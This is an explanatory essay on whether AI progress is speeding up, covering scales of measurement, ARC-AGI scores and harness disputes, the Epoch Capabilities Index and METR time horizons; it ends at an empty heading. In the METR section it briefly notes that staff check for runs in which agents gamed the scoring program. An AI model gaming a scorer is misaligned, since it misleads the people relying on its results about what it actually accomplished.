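# Is AI progress slowing or speeding up, and do small errors in judging its course compound?

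## What does it mean to say that AI progress is slowing or speeding up?

The pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is how much AI systems improve, on some stated measure, per month or per year. People who follow the field disagree about whether that pace is falling, holding steady or rising. They disagree partly about facts, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from using the same word for different quantities or plotting the same quantity on different scales.

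Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can then answer questions, write software or work through long tasks as "agents". Until about 2024, developers improved them mainly by adding training text and computation, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which produces a well-known series of reasoning tests. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which they train to write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first prominent ones.

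Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and the training process strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that earned a reward. The method works best where a computer can check the result, as it often can with code. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin explains that this is one reason AI has improved faster at programming than at most other skills.

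### Inputs, capabilities and effects

People use "AI progress" to mean at least three different things, and each can speed up while another slows. Inputs are the computation, money and researchers that developers use. Capabilities are what the finished models can do. Effects are the changes that follow in work and the economy.

Growth in AI inputs has recently slowed while capabilities have improved faster, at least by some measures. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Wiblin describes the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same group's combined score from many tests, as two to three times faster since September 2024 than in the two years before.

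The two can diverge because a better algorithm can improve results as much as extra chips would. Researchers therefore often speak of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company triples its computation and also finds a method that gets the same result with half as much, its effective compute rises sixfold.

The effects of AI are even more loosely tied to underlying progress. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop, but two months later he described a powerful alien tool that was shaking his profession. Wiblin could find no new ingredient behind the change. More data, computation and reinforcement learning had made mistakes at each step less likely, until handing over a whole task became quicker than doing it.

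A smooth rise in capability can produce a sudden change in use. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent cannot repair its errors, and each step succeeds or fails independently. An agent that is 98% reliable per step finishes 36% of such tasks, compared with 61% at 99% reliability and 78% at 99.5%. An improvement of 1.5 percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice in a single answer, turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. Real agents do repair some of their errors, so these numbers are only an illustration.

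Revenue is hard to place in this scheme because it is an effect that becomes an input. By Wiblin's figures, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, grew over six months at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year, while the world's supply of AI computation was tripling annually. The rental price of the H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half over roughly the same months. These figures suggest that demand was growing faster than supply. This is good evidence that customers found the models more useful, but only weak evidence of how much more capable the models had become.

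### Level, slope and change of slope

Suppose three companies start with models that score 100 on some test with no upper limit. The numbers are invented.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 113 | 107 |
| 2 | 120 | 123 | 117 |
| 3 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 4 | 140 | 134 | 146 |

The level is the score at a given moment, and all three companies have the same level in year 3. The slope, or pace of progress, is the gain per year. Over the third year, A gained 10 points, B gained 7 and C gained 13. Acceleration is a rise in the slope. C is accelerating because its yearly gain grows by 3 points each year, while B's shrinks by 3 and A's stays the same.

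Company B is slowing down, but it still improves every year and leads for the first two years. People who say AI is "hitting a wall" often confuse slower progress with no progress. The table also illustrates three mistakes a forecaster can make. A level error is being wrong about where AI stands now, a slope error is being wrong about how fast it is improving, and a shape error is being wrong about whether the pace will change. Someone who knew the year-3 scores and assumed that all three companies would keep gaining 10 points a year would be right about A and off by 6 points on each of the others.

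A is steady in absolute terms, but its percentage gain fell from 10% in the first year to 8.3% in the third, so by that measure it is slowing too.

With quantities that double, the choice of scale matters much more. Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. Take something that starts at 1 and doubles every seven months. It reaches 2 after seven months, 4 after fourteen and 64 after forty-two. On an ordinary axis the first doubling adds 1 and the sixth adds 32, so the curve appears to explode. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the same numbers form a straight line:

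x(t) = 2^(t/7), and so log₂ x(t) = t/7

where t is the number of months. The logarithm rises by one seventh every month, for ever. The explosion and the perfectly steady trend are the same data.

The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that models complete half the time. Until mid-2024, it doubled roughly every seven months. Wiblin reports that it has since doubled about every four months. This is an acceleration even on a logarithmic axis, where the slope rises from one seventh of a doubling per month to one quarter, or from about 3.3-fold growth a year to eightfold. If the doubling time kept shrinking, the logarithmic line would keep curving upward, and growth would be superexponential. Two people can agree on every data point and still disagree about whether progress is "accelerating" if one means on the ordinary axis and the other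 means on the logarithmic one.

### Does capability have a unit?

Temperature has a more or less correct scale, and it would be convenient if AI progress had one too. Celsius is an interval scale, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. It is not a ratio scale, because its zero is arbitrary, and 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. Claims about AI need scales with these properties. "Accelerating" compares the sizes of two gains, which requires at least an interval scale, and "doubling" requires a ratio scale.

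Equal gains in test scores don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. If one pupil goes from 40 to 60 marks in a French exam and another goes from 70 to 90, both have gained 20 marks, but we can't tell from the marks whether they have learned the same amount of French. We can still use the marks to rank pupils fairly well.

A ranking is too little to establish acceleration, and a line of calculus shows why. Let C(t) be a score that ranks models correctly over time. Any increasing function g of that score ranks them just as well. The slope of the rescaled score is g′(C) × C′, which is positive whenever C′ is positive, so "AI is getting better" survives every rescaling. The change of slope is

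g″(C) × (C′)² + g′(C) × C″

and its first term can have either sign, depending on how g bends. By choosing g, one can make a steady record speed up or slow down. Combined indexes do not escape this. The statistical model behind them assumes a particular curve linking ability to test scores, and the spacing between models depends on that assumption.

The best reply is to anchor the scale to something outside the tests rather than look for a unit inside them. The most popular anchor is task length, measured in hours, which have a true zero and are familiar to everyone. But treating hours as capability itself leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone believes. When task length doubles, the gain equals the entire starting level, so a year with more than one doubling would count as a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to the start of that year. Taking logarithms avoids this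 conclusion, but the analyst is then choosing a scale again.

The measurements also depend on who is timed. Wiblin points out that the people timed are new to the code, and that an employee who knows it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. If that ratio held for every task, the measured level would be ten times too high, but the doubling time would still be right. A ratio that changed with task length would distort the trend.

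Another way to measure progress is effective compute, or how many times more computation last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. This is a real multiple of a physical quantity. But researchers have to estimate the gain from better algorithms by comparing how well models perform, so the measure still depends on tests. A tenfold increase also doesn't necessarily add the same usefulness each time.

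Dates may be the most robust measure for a narrower range of questions. If one company's model reaches a given score in March and a rival's reaches it in September, the rival is six months behind, however the test is scaled. But the claim that a model is "six months ahead of trend" does depend on the scale, because it requires extending a trend line drawn on that scale.

Whether AI as a whole is improving faster has no answer until someone chooses a measure. One such measure is the length of tasks AI can complete, and we can determine whether its doubling time fell from seven months to four.

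### Floors, ceilings and the ARC-AGI tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Most are scored from 0 to 100%. Scores stay near zero while every task is too hard, even if models are improving (a floor effect), and can barely rise once nearly every task is too easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) defines benchmark saturation as the point where scores are so high that a test no longer distinguishes between models, and notes that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. Even if a model improved at a steady rate, its score would typically stay flat, climb steeply and then flatten again. The highest achievable score can also be below 100% because some questions are faulty. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions made up 2% of one widely used mathematics test and 42% of another.

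The ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, show both effects within two years. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is meant to be new to the model. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, is harder, and people take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for the original.

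*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported a score of 3% for o3 in May 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same test, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is a gain of about 93 points in eighteen months. Only 4.2 points remain, so gains on this test are certain to slow, no matter how quickly models improve.

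Some of the 93 points probably reflect practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, used the test's own number codes for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt didn't include them. The Foundation concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training data, and that developers can generate millions of similar ones to train on. Such practice raises a model's score more than its ability to handle something new.

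ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score for each level measures efficiency. It is the ratio of a strong human player's number of actions to the model's, squared, so a model that takes twice as many actions earns 25%. Later levels count for more, and the official test stops a model that uses five times as many actions as the typical person.

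Under these rules, a model that solved only the opening level of every game, just inside the action cut-off, would score about 0.3%. One that needed slightly more actions would score zero, the same as a model that had understood nothing. At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*, ddxgz noted that the next releases, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, improved on many other benchmarks but scored 0.43% and 0.18% on this one. ARC-AGI-3 alone would therefore have shown no progress that spring.

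Then the scores rose very quickly, and an argument began over how to run the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the software around a model is called a harness. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company, which keeps the model's visible notes from move to move but drops its hidden reasoning. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with this harness in July 2026. OpenAI then kept the hidden reasoning between moves and had the system summarise older material instead of cutting it off. These two changes tripled its scores, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons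 fair.

By September, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of result and calling the adapted one "provider adapter". The table shows the main scores on the part of the test that ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
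| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz is the source for GPT-6.2 Astra and, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. July's 7.8% and September's 99.9% come from different setups, so they aren't directly comparable. On the same setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous increase.

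Most of the jump must come from games that models had not understood before and now did, though the squared score could in principle exaggerate it. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has grasped how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The squared score could exaggerate progress if models were instead gradually becoming more efficient. A model that halves its actions twice, from 5 times the human number to 2.5 times and then 1.25 times, raises its score on a level from 4% to 16% to 64%.

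The choice of setup also affects how much progress the scores show for the autumn. Between GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the score rose by 7.6 points on the standard setup but by 0.1 on the adapted setup, because only 0.1 points were left to gain there.

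## Do combined benchmark scores show acceleration?

A test can't show whether models are still improving once they have reached its maximum score. Combining many tests, from easy to very hard, into a single score with no maximum can avoid this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks in this way, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. On this index, the best models have improved faster since 2024 than in the year before, and the faster pace held until at least September 2026. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, largely because no model clearly beat OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a year after its release in March 2023.

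### How the index joins different tests

Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, and a model from 2023 may share few benchmarks with one from 2026. The method for comparing them comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind. The method borrows from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams.

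The theory gives a person's chance of answering a question correctly, based on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Epoch applies the same formula to a model's score on a whole benchmark. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, also known as its discrimination:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

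A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

Epoch puts the difficulty of both ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a coding test, at 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and only 0.08 for WeirdML. For a model with a capability of 150, α(C − D) on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. The same calculation for WeirdML gives 0.37 and an expected score of 59%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML, so WeirdML can track progress for longer but separates similar models less sharply.

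The index links tests by using the formula in reverse, to infer capability and difficulty from scores. Suppose we know only that a model scored 72% on ARC-AGI. Its capability must be about 150. If it then scores 20% on a new test with the same slope, that test's difficulty must be about 156.6. Another model that scores 50% on the new test must also have a capability of about 156.6, even if it never took ARC-AGI. In practice, Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

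Epoch then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. These numbers mean little by themselves, but results on individual benchmarks show how large the differences are. In Epoch's data, GPT-4, whose combined score is about 126, answered 92% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K and 1% of the competition questions in OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5 answered 91% of those competition questions and 27% of the much harder FrontierMath problems.

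Epoch AI calls the scale linear, which would make it an interval scale, like Celsius. Under the formula, one extra point multiplies a model's odds of success by e^α, whatever its starting level. That factor is 1.23 on ARC-AGI and 1.08 on WeirdML. The spacing between scores still depends on the choice of formula, but the fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force scores to rise steadily or to speed up.

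### The bend in April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses data up to December 2025 to test whether the record score rose along one straight line or changed slope. It covers 149 models released over four years, 17 of which set a new record. Of the 5,000 dates tried for a single change in slope, 8 April 2024 left the smallest errors. The record rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 afterwards.

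A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters to adjust. Epoch compared the two using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters, and the bent line scored better on both. When the researchers resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on one measure and about 80% on the other. This is decent evidence of a speed-up, but its size and timing are uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

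The analysis allows only one bend, and it didn't test a smoothly rising curve. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous.

The date also fits poorly with the most popular explanation, that reasoning models caused the speed-up. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after that interval ended. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the same puzzle about the length of task that AI can complete. There the faster trend seems to begin in February or March 2024, and several models without built-in reasoning fit it.

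### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry ran a broader test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). They used the ECI and three other measures:

- the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME;
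- an index they built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

They fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Stays constant |
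| Reasoning split | two separate lines | Can differ between non-reasoning and reasoning models, with a jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two that meet | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
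| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises without limit as a fixed date approaches |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Denain and Barry judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, they used expanding-window cross-validation. They fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, measured its errors on later models, then added the next observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. They checked several forecast distances but treated six months ahead as the main one.

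They also checked how much the ranking of the curves depended on particular models. They prepared the data in four ways and reran the comparison after leaving out single observations or short stretches of time. If a curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns, they counted it among the best. They call this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with one straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, separating reasoning models from non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several other rising curves also did well, so the study supports the claim that the pace rose much more strongly than the claim that it rose once and then stayed constant. Two straight lines and a gentle curve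 give similar forecasts over six months, but their forecasts could be far apart over five years.

The reasoning split also has the advantage of hindsight over the other curves. Someone forecasting in early 2024 would have had no reason to plan for a separate line for reasoning models. Denain and Barry knew by 2026 that this division might matter, so its success is weaker evidence than if they had proposed it beforehand. They also point out that the label is imprecise. Over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and let models use more computation on each answer, and it isn't possible to separate the effects with these data.

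WeirdML V2 was the only measure that showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch suggests the test's rules may be responsible, because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. If this is right, the speed-up on the other measures is real but partly reflects the kinds of work developers trained for.

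The other explanation is that the test can't detect a change that did happen. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and the researchers could begin testing forecasts on it only in January 2025, after reasoning models had arrived. Both explanations may be true. Saturation is a less likely cause, because Epoch's later estimates of WeirdML's difficulty and slope imply an expected score of only about three quarters of the maximum for the best model of March 2026.

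The three measures that sped up lean heavily towards mathematics and programming. Both suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers, and developers have targeted them. Epoch warns that skills which are harder to check may not have sped up as much. The three results also aren't fully independent, since FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. If developers became better at training for popular benchmarks around 2024, several measures would speed up together even if general ability rose more steadily.

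### A jump, a slow year or a faster pace?

Scores jumped when the first reasoning models came out, but they have since risen too fast for the jump alone to explain. A one-off jump can look like a lasting change of pace because a straight line drawn across it will be too steep, even if scores then rise at the old rate. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out, the two trend lines were about 4.7 points apart, which is roughly nine months of progress at the old pace. If models had then returned to that pace, the record in June 2026 would have been about 148 instead of 162.5.

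The rise doesn't depend on the first few months either. OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points more in December 2024 than o1-mini had in September. From o1 to June 2026, the record still rose by about 13 points a year.

The jump helps explain why the estimated bend came so early. Epoch's first analysis forced its two lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump. It could reach the reasoning models' higher level only by starting the steeper line sooner. Extended backwards, the September 2026 trend line for reasoning models crosses the line for non-reasoning models in early February 2024, seven months before there were any reasoning models to measure. An estimated bend in the spring of 2024 is therefore compatible with a jump that autumn.

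But non-reasoning models had also begun to improve faster, and the start date matters here. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, came out almost a year later and scored 0.3 points higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that no later model had led for much more than three months.

Epoch starts its non-reasoning trend at GPT-4 because it considers this the first frontier model in the standard dataset. That choice is reasonable, but it means the line starts with an exceptional model and a year in which the record score barely rose. Without GPT-4, a straight line through the nine later non-reasoning record-holders rises about 11 points a year instead of 6. Reasoning models would then have improved about 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models, rather than more than twice as fast.

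Leaving out GPT-4 hides a slow year that really happened. Earlier scores suggest that AI was improving almost as fast before GPT-4 as it has since 2024, with a pause in between, but they are too uncertain for much confidence in this. In the extended data that Epoch used for the April 2024 finding, the record rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. But the 90% interval for the December 2021 record-holder, Google's GLaM, runs from 89 to 116.

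There is strong evidence that progress has been faster since 2024 than in 2023, but only weak evidence that it has been faster than in 2022. The acceleration looks dramatic if we treat 2023 as the normal pace, but modest if we treat it as a pause.

More frequent releases can also exaggerate progress. Suppose AI companies' internal models improve steadily by 10 points a year, and the companies switch from yearly to quarterly releases. On average, the best public model will then be about six weeks old instead of six months. That raises the average public record by nearly 4 points, even though the internal models are improving no faster. More releases also bring more chances for a model to set a record through a lucky measurement.

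Epoch's April study dealt with some of this. The researchers repeated the analysis with straight lines drawn between successive records, so that busy periods didn't count for more than quiet ones, and again with only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions stayed the same. Neither check removes the gain from releasing models sooner, but each change of schedule produces that gain only once, so it can't keep adding 14 points a year.

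### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

In early 2026, some people thought a second acceleration had begun. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after its predecessor, and two months later announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at hacking. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found signs of acceleration at Anthropic but thought it was too early to tell.

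Epoch had no official score for Mythos at the time. Outside estimates were about 161, which was close to the existing trend and, according to Todd, probably slightly too high. But on Anthropic's internal version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. A reader of the post pointed out that both results came from the same data, because the outside estimate was Anthropic's scores converted to Epoch's scale.

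The results are consistent with each other if Anthropic was catching up, which Todd suggested as one explanation. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 155, about 2 points below Epoch's trend line. Rising from 155 to 161 would take about five months at the industry's usual pace. But a score of 161 would put Anthropic only slightly above the line, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 later in April.

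Todd also thought that Anthropic might have increased training computation unusually sharply. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model, and a company can't keep making such large increases so quickly. Two other explanations would imply a lasting speed-up. Models might have learned general skills for long tasks, or AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers several times faster. Todd considered catching up, chance and extra computation more plausible, and stressed that Mythos was a single data point.

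One test Todd proposed was whether the next one or two big releases would also score above trend on the ECI. The table compares some of the record scores with the straight line Epoch fitted to reasoning models.

| Date | Model | Score | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
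| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 165.8 |

GPT-5.5 Pro scored somewhat above the line, but Claude Fable 5 was almost on it. Agreement up to June is weak evidence for the line, because Epoch AI fitted it to those models. GPT-6 Astra is a better test because Epoch drew the line without it. In September, Epoch's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, almost exactly what the line predicted.

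During the summer, the same record could have been mistaken for a slowdown. GPT-5.6 Sol in early July and Claude Opus 5 later that month both scored slightly less than Claude Fable 5, and by mid-August the record was 2 points below the trend. Within weeks, GPT-6 Astra brought it back to the trend.

The overall score can hide different rates of progress in different subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. Barry had already found in May that Anthropic's models tend to score higher on software than they do overall, and lower on mathematics. An index with more mathematics would therefore show less progress at Anthropic than one with more programming.

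Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index by mid-November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch changed its statistical method on 4 November, so scores from before and after that date aren't strictly comparable. The line from September gives a score of about 169 for early December, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175.

That interval is wide enough to hide a large change of pace for months. If the pace had doubled to 28 points a year in June 2026, a typical record-setting model wouldn't have risen above the interval until mid-November. If it had halved to 7, such a model wouldn't have fallen below the interval until mid-December. Several models in a row on the same side of the line would reveal a change sooner, but one surprising release is very weak evidence that progress has changed pace.

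## Is the length of task that AI can complete growing faster?

METR's time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, so it is easier to interpret than points on the Epoch index. The horizon has grown roughly twice as fast since 2024 as it did before, doubling every three or four months instead of about every seven. It is much less clear whether the doubling time is still shrinking, partly because METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to test the best models.

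### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of its 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

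Next, METR gives the same tasks to an AI agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent does each task in six separate runs, and a program scores each run. Staff then check for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human in minutes, and α and β are constants fitted to each model's results. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so each doubling of task length lowers the log odds by β. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. The 80% horizon is the length at which they are 4 to 1.

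For example, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Going from 59 minutes to 15 halves the task length about twice and raises the odds of success from 1 to 4, so each halving doubles the odds. This makes β equal to ln 2, or 0.69, and α about 4.1. With these values, the odds of success are 59 divided by t. A two-hour task has odds of about 1 to 2, or a 33% chance, and an eight-hour task has odds of about 1 to 8, or 11%.

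A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at its results over six runs on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only 3% of them.

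The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and using a computer. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons can also be much shorter in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% success, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as those for work inside OpenAI.

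### From seven months to less than four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ord reports that the doubling time was almost the same at two success thresholds, 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%, with a margin of error of about 40 days on the first figure.

In January 2026, METR replaced some tasks and added others, raising the total from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for both the old and new task sets. Brackets show 95% intervals where METR published them.

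| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days [162–223] | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days [129–211] | 131 days [107–161] |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised figure for the whole period still uses the old results for models from before 2023. Every model in the last row also counts towards the other two, so the three rows aren't separate pieces of evidence.

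Both columns show faster growth in recent years, but the size of the speed-up depends heavily on the tasks. A doubling time of 109 days multiplies the horizon by about 10 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, which makes the trend steeper because the early points fell and the late one rose. The interval for models from 2023 onward included the old doubling time of 196 days on the original tasks but not on the revised ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

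Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were far less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the trend's slope.

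The tasks of 2 to 30 minutes may also distort the trend. Nguyen and Fithian found that these tasks are about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in early 2025, so models were crossing this easier range just when the trend seemed to steepen.

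The flat stretch probably didn't create the speed-up, because METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time and so mostly smooths it over. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's published horizons, once rescaled, almost exactly match their own estimates of the models' underlying ability. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of literal task length. Horizons also kept growing quickly long after they had passed 30 minutes.

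### Running out of long tasks

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at four months per doubling.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. It had 19 software engineering tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's figures for how long people take are also least reliable for the long tasks. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the revised set.

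METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, called the revised set "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It didn't try to publish a precise figure for every later model.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results that included much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The Information reported that the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). That is about 110 days, which lies between METR's January estimates for models from 2023 onward and from 2024 onward. This suggests that the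 faster pace was not specific to the earlier tasks.

METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A working week therefore fairly describes the length of checkable technical tasks the best models can complete, but badly overstates what they can do on some other tasks.

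### Why small gains in reliability add so much length

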